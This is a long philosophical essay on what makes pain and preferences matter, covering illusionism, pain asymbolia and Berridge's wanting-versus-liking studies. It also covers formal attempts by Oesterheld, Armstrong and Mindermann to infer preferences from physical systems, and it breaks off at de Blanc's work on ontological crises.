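Frankish is an illusionist about consciousness. Philosophers use "phenomenal properties" to mean the what-it-is-like side of experience, which is supposedly private to the person having it and impossible to capture in any description of the brain's workings. Illusionists deny that experiences have such properties and try to explain why they seem to.

Frankish's preferred explanation starts from the body's reactions. When someone steps on a nail, the injury changes their attention, expectations, motivation and emotions all at once. The brain monitors these changes and represents them in a much simplified form, so the person seems to be aware of a single awful quality. Dennett compared this to the icons on a computer screen, which let people use the machine without knowing what goes on inside it.

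The philosopher Galen Strawson objects that if illusionists were right, nobody would ever have suffered or caused anyone pain. Frankish replies that Hippocrates did not deny that people had seizures when he said that epilepsy was not a divine affliction. We can pick out pain by example. A man who has just been punched on the nose is in a state he dislikes very much, and illusionists and their critics disagree about what that state consists of.

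That seems a good answer to Strawson, but a more careful critic can grant that the state exists and ask whether it is still as bad as we thought. Kammerer, who is also an illusionist, raised this question in *The Normative Challenge for Illusionist Views of Consciousness* (2019). He imagines a man called Piotr who wakes every night and spends an hour in the worst pain imaginable, unable to move or speak. By morning he has forgotten it, and it has no lasting effect on him. The feeling itself therefore seems to be what makes those hours so bad.

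Suppose Piotr has a twin whose brain does exactly the same things but who has no phenomenal properties. Kammerer accepts that the twin's state is bad. But if phenomenal pain is bad in its own right, it would be an amazing coincidence for the twin's state to be as bad as Piotr's. According to illusionism, everyone who has ever been in pain lacked phenomenal properties, as the twin does.

Frankish thinks the comparison is unfair. People imagine Piotr by remembering their own worst pain and telling themselves that it was phenomenal, but they imagine the twin by thinking of a short list of desires and judgements, which seems less terrible. If illusionism is true, the pain they remember was also a state like the twin's.

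Frankish also proposes a purer version of the test, in which Piotr's pain keeps its phenomenal quality but has no effect on him. Piotr is not tense, his heart doesn't race, he can think calmly about pleasant things, he has no wish for relief, and he does not even believe that he is in pain. Frankish cannot imagine that this man is in agony, and he has no intuition that this would be worse than having all the reactions without the phenomenal quality.

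Someone who believes in phenomenal properties could answer that the feeling and the reactions are different things that always occur together. Our failure to imagine one without the other would not make them the same. So Frankish has not shown that illusionism is true, but he has shown that the story of Piotr is poor evidence that illusionism makes pain less bad.

Frankish thinks pain is bad because of what it does to people. It seizes their attention, disrupts their thinking, and leaves them anxious, helpless and desperate for relief. On this view, the choice between judging by feeling and judging by mechanism largely disappears, because a complete account of these reactions would be an account of the feeling. Ana would learn how her friend is doing by finding out which of the reactions remain. With other animals, she would ask what kind of concern each one calls for, given its sensitivities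 and reactions, rather than look for a line between those with an inner light and those without.

### From feelings to desires

Kammerer starts from a similar view of the mind but concludes, more radically, that phenomenal consciousness should have no special place in ethics. If materialism is true, phenomenal consciousness either does not exist or differs from how it seems when we attend to it. If it does not exist, it cannot be what makes pain bad. For the case where it exists but is not as it seems, he offers two arguments for the same conclusion.

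The argument from indeterminacy concerns other species. Suppose scientists find that human feelings consist in the brain broadcasting information to many of its systems at once. An octopus might have something only partly similar. Even complete knowledge of its nervous system might not settle whether this is similar enough to count as feeling. People would have to decide how to use the word, and Kammerer thinks that an octopus's moral status should not depend on such a decision.

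The argument from justification applies to everyone. We were sure that pain is bad because we seemed to observe its badness directly. If introspection misleads us about what pain is, it may also mislead us about its value, and our confidence that pain is bad deserves the same suspicion as other confident moral judgements.

Kammerer suggests turning to desires. On this account, an animal's pain is bad because the animal wants it to stop and it continues. He thinks we can define a desire by what it does, so there will be a fact about which creatures have desires. He allows that desires vary enormously, from whatever a bacterium may have to a person's wish to go on caring about somebody, and he expects them to matter to different degrees.

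Kammerer's own arguments probably apply to desires too. Whether the octopus has desires depends on which functional definition of desire we choose, and we could choose a stricter or looser one. Our own desires may also seem important to us largely because we feel them, as we feel hunger and fear. The philosopher Leonard Dung has defended the traditional emphasis on feeling against Kammerer's arguments. In his reply, *Sentientism Still Under Threat* (2024), Kammerer maintains that every plausible physicalist theory of consciousness must include some degree of illusion.

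Frankish and Kammerer agree about most of what goes on in a person in pain, but disagree about how much of our concern about pain depended on a false picture of it. Frankish's position seems more natural for someone like Ana. She wanted her friend's pain to stop long before she had any theory of consciousness, and it is hard to believe she would stop caring if she learned that introspection simplifies what goes on in us.

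### Harm without feeling

Peter Carruthers had already argued that desires matter even without feelings. *Sympathy and Subjectivity* (1999) assumes that the mental states of animals, except possibly the great apes, are not conscious, and that states which are not conscious have no feel, so a dog's pain does not feel like anything. Carruthers still thinks we can properly sympathise with the dog, because the most basic kind of mental harm is thwarted desire. In *Suffering without Subjectivity* (2004), he argued that such an animal could also suffer.

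Even readers who are certain that dogs have feelings can ask what they would owe a dog that had none. The philosopher Neil Levy sees a practical advantage in Carruthers's kind of answer. People who disagree about whether insects and other arthropods are conscious may find it easier to agree that these animals have other kinds of mental states, and Levy thinks those states can account for much of an animal's moral standing.

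The philosopher Chris Heathwood argues the opposite using an imaginary chess player. This being has the goal of winning and reliably acts on it, but winning doesn't appeal to it and losing doesn't bother it. It wins the way the chess computer Deep Blue did. Heathwood concludes that it gets nothing out of winning, so satisfying this sort of desire does it no good.

Carruthers offers his own imaginary character, Phenumb, who has desires without any feelings. Phenumb seems easier to sympathise with than the chess player, perhaps because he thinks his projects are worth pursuing. If so, a being may need a stake in its goals before thwarting them can harm it. Whether it can have a stake without any experience at all remains open, since one can picture Phenumb as a conscious person who merely lacks emotion.

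### Whether suffering is partly ours to define

Tomasik accepts that consciousness is nothing beyond what brains and similar systems do, and concludes that it is partly up to us which processes count as suffering. He compares asking whether a digital mind is really conscious to asking whether a rock that people eat on is really a table. Someone could know everything about the rock and still have to decide whether to call it a table.

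On his website Reducing Suffering, he says that people take in information, process it and act, as simple computer programs do, but in a much more sophisticated way. He thinks the difference is one of degree, with no sharp boundary. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he is willing to give a thermostat's "preference" for a certain temperature an extremely small weight, but says it is probably better to thwart ten million thermostats than to leave one mouse shivering for 30 seconds. He is undecided about how much enormous numbers of simple processes would matter.

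In 2017 a critic from another research group argued that if the definition of suffering is up to us, suffering is too vague to act on. The critic imagined someone announcing that a thing with a made-up name is the worst thing in the world, that everyone must work to prevent it, and that there is no objective way to tell where it occurs. Nobody would know what to do. Tomasik and Yudkowsky both take minds to be computations, but Tomasik believes that many animals suffer, while Yudkowsky has said he is confident that they don't. The critic asked what could show that either of them is wrong under such a definition.

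Tomasik answered that we can judge definitions of consciousness by how well they fit with our empathy, with principles against discrimination and with cognitive science, much as we judge definitions of justice. A colleague added that people talk sensibly about tables without an exact definition. The critic replied that if "suffering" gets its meaning only from its place in ordinary language, it loses that meaning far from ordinary cases, and Tomasik's group wanted to apply it to simulated brains and even video game characters. The critic also warned that people who think it vital to eliminate suffering, and who feel free to define it for themselves, could justify almost anything.

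The critic also attacked the idea that suffering is a computation. With enough ingenuity, someone could interpret the movements of kernels in a shaken bag of popcorn as the steps of a program that simulates torture, though under another interpretation the same movements would not simulate torture. Tomasik has conceded that no physical system has a single objectively correct interpretation as a computation, though he thinks some interpretations are more natural than others.

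The popcorn objection is weaker against Frankish's version of the view, because he defines pain by its effects on the creature that has it, and a bag of popcorn has no attention to seize and does not try to escape. The objection about animals is harder to answer, because people who agree on all the effects may still disagree about which of them are enough. But this vagueness matters only in borderline cases. A man with an injured nerve who cannot sleep is suffering on any definition that Tomasik or his critic would accept, and we can help him without deciding whether thermostats suffer. Where the answer depends on a definition, it would be more honest to say so than to claim that science has discovered who suffers. The critic's group hopes to represent every experience as an exact mathematical object, which would remove the vagueness, but in 2017 its predictions were still untested.

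### Pain asymbolia

People with pain asymbolia seem to lack some components of pain, although these arguments mostly treat pain as a single whole. The fullest evidence comes from *Asymbolia for pain* (Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda, 1988), which studied six patients with brain damage. To count as asymbolic, a patient had to be alert and cooperative and perceive pain normally, but show little or no reaction to it anywhere on the body.

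The team applied heat, pinpricks, pinching and heavy pressure to the patients, squeezed their calf muscles and Achilles tendons, and threatened them with slaps and with needles near the eyes. The patients flinched little or not at all. None groaned or became angry, and some laughed.

The team used an electric current to measure pain thresholds in three of the six patients. Griffith and Kind report that these three first called the current painful at an average of 5.1 milliamps, compared with 3.9 for five people without the condition. The difference of about 30 percent was not significant in such small groups. But the gap between the painful and intolerable levels of current was more than 600 percent greater in the patients. They seemed to know roughly when a current was painful but to tolerate far more of it.

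Grahek took such cases to show pain without painfulness. A patient in a 1937 report said "it hurts a bit, but it doesn't bother me". Griffith and Kind doubt that these patients are in pain. In a 1931 study of ten patients, two remembered that the doctors had hurt them but said they had not felt it, and five recovered from asymbolia as they recovered from a language disorder. If a patient has trouble understanding the word "pain", her reports are weak evidence of whether she is in pain.

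Duval and Klein (2025) reply that brain damage rarely affects only one function, so we should expect other symptoms alongside asymbolia. Some asymbolic patients had no language disorder and still described what they felt as pain. People would also naturally struggle to describe an experience that had changed so much. Duval and Klein also point to more familiar cases, such as patients on morphine who stop minding their pain. These replies leave Grahek's reading possible but unproven, and Duval and Klein themselves prefer another.

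The philosopher Colin Klein, in *What pain asymbolia really shows*, argues that asymbolic patients have lost a general capacity to care about their bodies, so their indifference extends well beyond pain. The 1988 study fits this view well. Five of the six patients also failed to react to verbal threats, which are not painful, and the patients seemed unable to learn to protect themselves. If Klein is right, we learn less from the condition about the parts of pain than about what it takes for pain to matter to someone. The condition would also be a very poor model for the relief Ana wants for her friend, because he should still care if he puts his hand on a hot stove.

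The anatomical evidence is mixed. All six patients had damage to the insula, a region deep inside the brain, and Berthier and his colleagues suggested that this cut the link between sensation and emotion. But a later case report describes a patient with widespread damage to the insula, the anterior cingulate and the amygdala who still felt and expressed pain, sometimes excessively. His reports, facial expressions, voice, withdrawal from the stimulus and automatic bodily responses were consistent with one another. The case is compatible with the claim that unpleasantness is a brain process, since the process may occur elsewhere in the brain or be able to move, but it is a reason not to infer another person's suffering from activity in one part of a scan.

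### Wanting and liking

Pleasure also seems to have parts. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge studies them in rats and mice by filming their faces. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do. Berridge treats the licking as a sign of "liking", the immediate pleasure of the taste, and the effort an animal makes to get the sugar as a sign of "wanting".

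In one set of experiments, his team used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the parts of rats' brains that drive them to seek rewards. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without artificial feeding. But the rats still licked their lips as much as ever when the researchers put sugar solution into their mouths. In another experiment, mice with a genetic change that left extra dopamine active in their brains went more quickly and directly to a sweet reward than ordinary mice did, but their faces showed no greater pleasure in the taste. So the team could lower or raise wanting without a matching change in liking.

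Liking depends on other chemicals, including the brain's own opioids, acting in a few small areas that Berridge calls hedonic hotspots. One is in the nucleus accumbens and another is in the ventral pallidum. Stimulating either with opioids increases liking only if the other also responds. Rats with damage to the ventral pallidum react with disgust to normally pleasant tastes.

All this relies on the most modest claim about mechanism, because a rat's licking is only evidence of pleasure. The separation may also be imperfect, since Berridge and his colleague Morten Kringelbach have suggested that the eager, seeking state dopamine produces may itself be slightly pleasant. Still, the results fit what happens to many people with addictions, who crave a drug intensely but get little enjoyment from it. Some people with depression seem to have the reverse problem and are not motivated to do things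 they would still enjoy.

The components of pain may not separate in the same way. Shriver, whose work on the two pain pathways introduced Ana to the subject, argues that the unpleasantness of physical pain and the desire to escape it do not separate in either humans or rats. If so, an operation that removed her friend's urge to escape the pain would also remove its unpleasantness, and Ana would have one less worry.

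### Four kinds of welfare

One recent classification lists four kinds of welfare that depend on a person's own perspective. Hedonic states are feeling good and feeling bad. Felt desires are cravings, fears and other urges that draw a person's attention. Belief-like preferences are judgements that one thing is better than another, such as a smoker's view that quitting would be better. Choice-based preferences are what people choose, or would choose if they could.

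The table applies each kind to a patient with pain asymbolia who is pricked with a pin, an addict who takes a drug he wants but doesn't enjoy, and an agent without feelings that fails to reach its goals. For the first case, it assumes Grahek is right that the patient feels no unpleasantness.

| What counts as welfare | Asymbolic patient | Addict who wants without liking | Agent with goals but no feelings |
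|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonic states | Not harmed, because nothing feels bad | Gains little, apart from relief if the craving was unpleasant | Cannot be well or badly off |
| Felt desires | Not harmed, because there is no urge to escape | Gains a great deal, because the craving was strong | Cannot be well or badly off |
| Belief-like preferences | Harmed only if the patient judges the injury to be bad | Harmed if he thinks it would be better to stop | Harmed if it judges that its goals matter |
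| Choice-based preferences | Not harmed, if the patient holds out the hand for more | Gains, because he chose the drug | Harmed, because it failed to get what it was pursuing |

The patient's column is the most uniform, since people with asymbolia sometimes offer the examiner another part of the body. This uniformity should make us suspicious of all four rows, because something has gone badly wrong for a person who will hold a lighted match until it almost burns her fingers, as a patient in a 1948 study did. On most of these views, her later burns would be bad for her, but her indifference now would not. To say that the indifference itself is bad for her, we would have to appeal to what she would want if she still cared about her body, or to an idea of welfare that does not depend on her perspective.

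The case of the addict divides the views most sharply. Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates an overwhelming desire every morning for another dose. The addict has a lifelong supply, so he can satisfy the desire every day. If each satisfied desire adds to welfare, the drug makes him much better off. Yet hardly anyone would agree to take it, and the natural explanation is that they judge such a life to be worse as a whole. This is a reason to give the addict's considered judgement more weight than his craving. Tomasik's intuition is also that liking should take priority over wanting, and he expects most people in the addict's position to wish they did not have the craving.

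Choice looks like the weakest of the four. A person with locked-in syndrome can hardly act on any choice, yet things may matter to him as much as to anyone. And a mind whose emotional signal was reversed before it reached action would choose the opposite of what its emotions favored. Choices are useful mainly as evidence of what somebody feels or judges. If that is right, the agent in the last column has a welfare only if it is more like Phenumb than like Heathwood's chess player.

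The other three all seem to matter, and there is no obvious way to weigh them against each other. Ana's friend might face this problem if his operation worked the way *When Pain Isn't Painful*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, says lobotomies did, and relieved only his anxiety about the pain. He would still feel bad whenever he put weight on the leg, but he would no longer dread the stairs or lie awake wondering whether the pain would get worse. He might honestly judge that his life was going well. A hedonist would tell Ana that her friend still needed help with the pain, and she could agree without thinking he was wrong about his life.

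## Reading preferences off the mind that has them

Ana might decide to go by what her friend prefers without settling what pain is, but she then has to find out what he prefers. He tells her that he wants the operation, but he has booked it twice and cancelled it each time the evening before. Perhaps he does want it and a fear of hospitals stops him. Perhaps he wants to keep his brain as it is and tells Ana what he thinks she wants to hear. His words conflict with his choices, and both come from a process in his brain that she can't observe.

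The blogger niplav (2023) divides the difficulty into two problems. The identification problem is to say which physical systems have preferences, and the location problem is to say where in those systems the preferences are. Nobody doubts that Ana's friend has preferences, so the problem in this case is location. Both problems are easier to see in something simpler than a brain.

### What a thermostat prefers

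In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik asks whether a thermostat set to 22.5°C prefers the room to be at that temperature, and whether someone who opens a window on a cold day violates its preference. The thermostat behaves as if it had one. But niplav points out that if behaviour is the only test, every physical system has preferences, and any system in equilibrium has achieved them, including a marble at the bottom of a bowl. We could require something more like an agent, but evolution is arguably enough like an agent to qualify, and nobody thinks we are obliged to create large stores of DNA for its sake.

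In a comment on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an essay by Stuart Armstrong, one reader argued that a thermostat has a goal. It measures the room's temperature, and the power of its heater limits how hard it can pursue that goal. Anyone can change the goal by turning the dial, and two thermostats with different settings will work against each other in the same room. The reader was also willing to credit thermostats with extremely limited experiences, but admitted that most people are not.

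The dial seems to be an important difference from the marble, because it stands for a goal. It is less clear that the preference is located there. Suppose an electrician wires the heater backwards, so that it comes on only when the room is warmer than 22.5°C. The dial still reads 22.5. If we look only at the dial, we have to say that the device wants 22.5°C and pursues it very badly. If we count the wiring as part of the preference, we have to say that it wants to get away from 22.5°C and pursues that well, and then no thermostat could ever make a mistake.

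The same problem arises with people. niplav notes that if we read preferences off choices and assume no irrationality, we can never find an unfulfilled preference, because each person might be doing what they prefer at every moment. On this reading, Ana's friend wanted to book the operation, then wanted to cancel it, and has got what he wanted four times.

### Oesterheld's formula

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, tries to handle both problems with a single formula. He starts with a world that has no list of agents or utility functions, which economists usually take as given. His world is a cellular automaton, a set of cells, each in one of a few possible states, with a rule that determines the next state of the whole set. A "structure" is any finite collection of cells in their current states. It might be a brain, a thermostat, or part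 of a thermostat and part of the wall.

The next step is to ask which utility functions a structure embodies. Oesterheld treats each function *u* as a hypothesis about what somebody was trying to achieve when they chose the structure. Nobody actually chose it, but the fiction allows him to use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. For a structure *a* at a given time:

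*P*(*u* | *a*) = *P*(*a* | *u*) × *P*(*u*) / *P*(*a*).

*P*(*u*) is the plausibility of the goal before anyone looks at the structure, and Oesterheld suggests giving simpler goals more. *P*(*a* | *u*) is the chance that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise *u* would pick this structure. It is high when the structure serves *u* well and few other structures would serve it as well. A refrigerator increases disorder in the universe, but it doesn't count as wanting to, because almost anything else in its place would increase disorder too. *P*(*a*) is the sum of *P*(*a* | *u*) × *P*(*u*) over all the goals, and dividing by it makes the results add up to 1.

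The welfare of the structure is then the average of what the different functions assign to the whole history of the world, *h*, weighted by these probabilities:

*U*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*u* | *a*) × *u*(*h*), summed over all utility functions *u*.

Finally, he adds up *U*(*a*) for every structure at every time, and the best history is the one with the largest total. He expects rocks to have no effect on which history is best, because the function that best fits a rock should give every history the same value.

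Here is a toy version for the thermostat, with invented numbers and only three possible goals.

| Goal of the imagined chooser | Prior probability | Chance of picking this device | Product | Probability given the device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the room at 22.5°C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.060 | 0.88 |
| Keep the room cold | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| Nothing in particular | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.09 |

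The products add up to 0.068, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. Let each of the first two goals be worth 1 when achieved and 0 otherwise, and let the indifferent function always give 0. The thermostat's welfare is then 0.88 with the window shut and the room at 22.5°C, and 0.03 with the window open and the room cold.

Now Ana's friend is in the room too, and he would like some fresh air. The same method gives a probability of 0.9 that he wants the window open and 0.1 that he wants it shut. Opening it gives a total of 0.9 + 0.03 = 0.93, and keeping it shut gives 0.1 + 0.88 = 0.98, so Ana should keep the window shut for the sake of the thermostat.

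She could avoid this by multiplying her friend's utilities by ten, which would bring the totals to 9.03 and 1.88. The formula allows this because *u* and 10 × *u* represent the same preferences, but it gives no reason to do it. Oesterheld openly sets aside the problem of comparing different individuals' utilities. In the published version, he also concedes that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total. Nobody can compute the sums, even for a simple automaton, so it is hard to find out whether they would.

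The formula also avoids the location problem more than it solves it, because it counts every collection of cells instead of picking out the part of Ana's friend that has the preferences. His brain gets a term, his brain and skull together get another, and so does all of him except one fingernail. Because the total includes every agent that ever comes into existence, it also seems open to an objection that niplav raises against preference utilitarianism more generally. An agent might prefer that as many copies of this very preference exist as possible. A theory that counts each new copy would imply that we should fill the universe with them.

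Still, Oesterheld's proposal has an advantage over the behaviourism that attributed preferences to the marble. The formula assigns a structure a strong preference for something only if the structure is unusually good at bringing it about, and being unusually good is a matter of degree.

### Believing that one's preferences are fulfilled

In the first formula, welfare depends on what actually happens, as it does on the world-state view. Oesterheld, in *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models* (2018), offers a variant for people who think that welfare depends on the state of someone's mind. It equates happiness with believing that one's preferences are fulfilled. He keeps the same probabilities but replaces the actual value of the history with the value one would expect from the information stored in the agent:

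*H*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*u* | *a*) × *E*[*u*(*h*) | *a*].

The two measures give different results when Ana's friend hides his pain from her. Suppose there is a probability of 0.9 that she wants him free of pain, which we represent with a function that equals 1 if he is and 0 if he isn't, and a probability of 0.1 that she is indifferent. He is in pain, so *U* = 0.9 × 0 = 0. But he has told her he is well and walks without a limp when she visits, and on the evidence in her memory the chance that he has recovered is 0.95. So *H* = 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. In this respect, things are going about as badly as they could for her by the first measure, but very well by the second. If he instead recovers abroad and never writes, *U* is higher than *H*.

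Anyone who thinks the deceived husband is badly off will prefer *U*. *H* has trouble even as a measure of happiness, because it depends on what an ideal reasoner could infer from a person's brain, and people are not ideal reasoners. In Oesterheld's example, a driver knows the accident statistics for his region, which imply that he has a 0.01 percent chance of dying in a crash next year. Like most drivers, he thinks he is better than average, so he puts the chance at 0.0001 percent. He feels safer than he should, so *H* rates him as less happy than he is.

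The formula also doesn't distinguish old beliefs from new ones. Learning that you have won the lottery is much more thrilling than having known it for ten years. Oesterheld considers giving more weight to what the person is currently thinking about. He also suggests looking at the algorithm a brain carries out rather than all the information one could extract from it, but that suggestion brings back the difficulty about the bag of popcorn.

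### The agent that always turns left

Both formulas rely on the assumption that agents are roughly rational. If a driver's steering wheel has jammed to the left and we look only at where the car goes, we would naturally conclude that the driver wants to turn left. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we can learn about an agent's preferences without that assumption.

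Armstrong and Mindermann describe a mind as a pair made up of a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. *R* specifies how much the agent values each action in each situation. The planner turns *R* into behaviour and contains all the agent's rationality and all its errors. They then suppose that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so there is nothing more to learn by watching. A pair fits this complete record of behaviour, π, if *p*(*R*) = π.

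Take an agent that turns left at every junction. Three very different pairs fit it perfectly.

| Reading of the agent | Value of turning left | Value of turning right | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Left, whatever the values are |
| It loves turning left | 1 | 0 | The action with the higher value |
| It hates turning left | −1 | 0 | The action with the lower value |

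Many other pairs fit too. The agent might want to reach the sea, which is on the right, but have a planner that turns left regardless. *Any* reward function fits, because we can always pair it with a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is.

These readings call for incompatible ways of helping the agent. If it loves turning left, we should clear the road on the left, and if it hates turning left, we should block that road. An agent's regret is the gap between the best possible result for it and the result it gets. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a helper does, the regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function consistent with everything the agent has ever done.

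Preferring simpler theories, as scientists often do when several fit the data, doesn't rule out even a silly-sounding one like "it hates turning left and always chooses what it hates". Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. Any program that produces a fitting pair can also produce the behaviour, by running the planner on the reward function. A program that produces the behaviour needs only a few more lines to construct any of the three readings in the table. So all three are about as simple as any fitting pair can be. Taking running time into account as well doesn't rule them out.

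Minus signs create an even more awkward problem. The pair that seems most sensible for Ana's friend has a reward function on which he wants to be rid of his pain and a planner that pursues this imperfectly. If we put a minus sign on both, he wants to keep the pain and his planner reliably works against what he wants. This new pair predicts exactly the same behaviour, and its program is only a couple of symbols longer.

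Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that the sensible pair is much more complicated than the silly ones, so preferring simpler pairs would lead us away from it. They discuss an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account of these people would have to include the strength of this bias and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them.

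They present this part as a conjecture, and it is the weaker part of the paper. Human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program that produces it might work by pursuing goals and making characteristic mistakes. In that case the sensible pair would be among the simplest. But its reverse would be about as simple, so simplicity would not tell us whether Ana's friend wants relief or wants to avoid it and is hopeless at doing so.

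### What an observer has to add

People can judge what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions because they concern which preferences are likely and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong's *Normative assumptions* gives the example that when people say they regret something, they are right. If Ana's friend says after each cancellation that he wishes he had gone through with the operation, this assumption counts the cancellations as errors. We can't trust everything people say about what they want, because they lie, mislead and leave things out, and he may be doing so to please her.

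The reader who defended the thermostat suggested assuming only that agents learn. Suppose a very small child sits at a table with a cupcake and a cricket, eats the cricket and cries. We learn little from one such episode, but if by the fiftieth the child reliably takes the cupcake and smiles, we can infer that the child prefers the cupcake, and we can start treating crying and smiling as further evidence of preferences. The assumption is modest and probably true of most people most of the time, but it is less useful for decisions that people face only once or twice, such as brain surgery.

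Could Ana do better by looking at the mechanism? Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house and has to decide whether to call, or match, Bob's bet. Only one possible hand beats hers, but Bob has been playing as if he has it. Alice calls. She may want the money, estimate her chance of winning from the cards, which make a win very likely, and call if that chance is above a half. Or she may be in love with Bob and want to flatter him by losing, so she estimates her chance of winning from his confidence and calls if it is below a half. Her choice is the same either way, but the steps that lead to it are different.

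So the process behind a choice can reveal things the choice itself doesn't, provided we know what the parts of the process mean. A variable in a computer program may have a helpful name such as "chance of winning", but the parts of a brain aren't labelled. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong distinguishes knowing a system's wiring from knowing which parts of it are beliefs, which are preferences and which select actions. Someone with a complete diagram could swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" and still have a diagram of the same shape. To rule this out, we have to add assumptions about preferences, for example that they change more slowly than beliefs, or that a sudden change in them usually comes with a personal crisis. He isn't sure whether a few such assumptions would be enough. One commenter wondered whether any part of the system has to correspond to preferences, since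 they might be something observers infer from the whole system.

Another of Armstrong's examples, from *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, shows why this matters for anybody considering an operation. An agent keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then it keeps pressing another. We know its entire algorithm, and there is nothing else to know, but this doesn't tell us what the switch did to its preferences. The switch might have overridden what the agent wanted, as forced brain surgery would, freed it to do what it had wanted all along, or changed which button it enjoys pressing. If surgeons operate on Ana's friend and he begins to take the stairs without complaint, she could describe the change in any of these ways.

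A sceptical reader compared the agent to a retractable pen and asked what the pen's values were. The comparison seems fair for so simple an agent, but Armstrong replied that many human values behave similarly, changing with circumstances that we aren't sure are relevant.

*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* concludes that having a certain preference is an interpretation we adopt for a purpose, not a fact about an agent. Humans find one interpretation of each other natural because they evolved to predict people using empathy. Similarly, an angry god seemed a simple explanation of thunder because human brains are built to recognise anger, although a full description of anger would be far longer than the laws of electromagnetism.

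A commenter, Veedrac, objected that there is an objective sense in which people like things. A temperature scale can give hotter objects larger numbers or smaller ones, and neither choice is wrong, but some objects really are hotter than others. Armstrong answered that an outside observer would still not assign humans any particular set of preferences, and that it is enough for people to define their own using empathy and reflection.

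Veedrac seems right about people who are in pain. Ana's friend does not need an interpretation to know that he would rather the pain stopped. But Armstrong is right that an observer cannot infer this from his behaviour without a further premise about which of his states are likings. The friend may know from felt experience whether he likes or dislikes a state, but everyone else has to assume that he is like them.

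### The brain as an election

Perhaps Ana's friend has no single answer to give. In the essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik describes a decision as an election among parts of the brain. Neurons and larger subsystems push for different actions, and the bigger coalition determines what the person does. If 55 percent of the votes are for staying up to answer a comment online and 45 percent are for going to sleep, the person stays up, but the preference is weak because the margin is only 10 points. Pulling a hand out of scalding water wins by a landslide with an enormous turnout. Tomasik counts both the margin and the number of votes in judging how much a preference matters.

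Tomasik argues that in ordinary cases it makes no difference whether we count the votes ourselves or accept the result. Either way, the person who stays up slightly prefers to do so. On this view, Ana's friend may have cancelled the operation by a narrow margin, in which case going ahead would have been only slightly worse for him than cancelling, judged by his own preferences. But the voting is a metaphor, and no scan can provide a count. Tomasik also has to decide which subsystems get a vote, which raises the location problem again.

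Mechanism does matter when it makes a mind's choices misrepresent what it feels. Tomasik imagines an artificial mind whose emotional centre sends a signal that is reversed before it reaches the part that controls action. Whenever the emotional centre registers agony, the mind acts to prolong it. Its choices suggest that it wants to suffer. Tomasik calls this a rigged election and would stop the suffering, because he would go by what the mind felt.

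Few people would disagree with Tomasik, but his case relies on our knowing where the reversal is. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair would explain exactly this behaviour just as well, as that of a mind that enjoys the state and has nothing wrong with it. We call the state agony because Tomasik has told us it is. In a real brain we would have to look for other signs, such as a racing heart. If those were reversed too, the mind would be as calm as Piotr in Frankish's version of the story, and an outsider would have no evidence of agony.

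Tomasik is similarly cautious about what people say they prefer, which can be confused, badly informed or shaped by what others expect. People are also often wrong about what they will like. He thinks the brain's response to an experience should arguably count for more than a forecast beforehand or a memory afterwards, as when someone wants a drug but doesn't like it. But this rule would be hard to apply to Ana's friend, who cannot sample the operation before he decides. It might also give too much weight to the calm of a man who has lost the capacity to object.

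The rule is also dangerous if misused, as Tomasik recognises. Suppose we could establish that a person's neurons would on the whole accept a kick in the knee in return for a trip to an amusement park, but the person refuses. Tomasik's intuition is that we shouldn't kick them, because it would violate their liberty, though he feels some sympathy for the neurons that would miss out on the rides. He is more inclined to intervene in the reverse case, where the person accepts the kick but the neurons would mind it more than they would enjoy the park. He therefore leans against the kick in both cases, which suggests that a reluctance to hurt people influences him at least as much as the neurons' overall preference.

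He calls the general danger neural authoritarianism. People who second-guess someone's introspection may be less accurate than the introspection itself. Even if they were more accurate, people would resent such control, and corrupt leaders could use it to justify whatever they liked. He concludes that we should usually err on the side of personal freedom, while allowing methods that influence a choice without removing any options.

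Armstrong and Mindermann identify the same danger through different reasoning. Under their definitions, a robot that served an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from that person. They acknowledge in a footnote that they have not yet found a way to represent "mental integrity" or "self-determination". These may be among the things a person cares about most, and Ana's friend might well want to decide for himself, even if he decides badly. Ana could offer to stay with him on the evening before the next appointment. If fear was the problem, her company might help, and he would still be free to cancel.

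## Translating a preference into a better model of the world

Suppose Ana's friend keeps his next appointment, and she knows exactly what both of them want. She still has a problem, because she formed her preference using her old idea of pain, and the operation may leave him in a state that idea doesn't cover. Dai's coin-collecting robot has a simpler version of this problem, because its programmers wrote down its utility function, so nobody has to guess what it prefers.

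The obvious remedy is to translate the old preference into the terms of the new world model. Peter de Blanc worked out a way to do this for very simple agents in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*.

### De Blanc's map

One of de Blanc's examples is an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. It understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, it no longer knows which states count as success.

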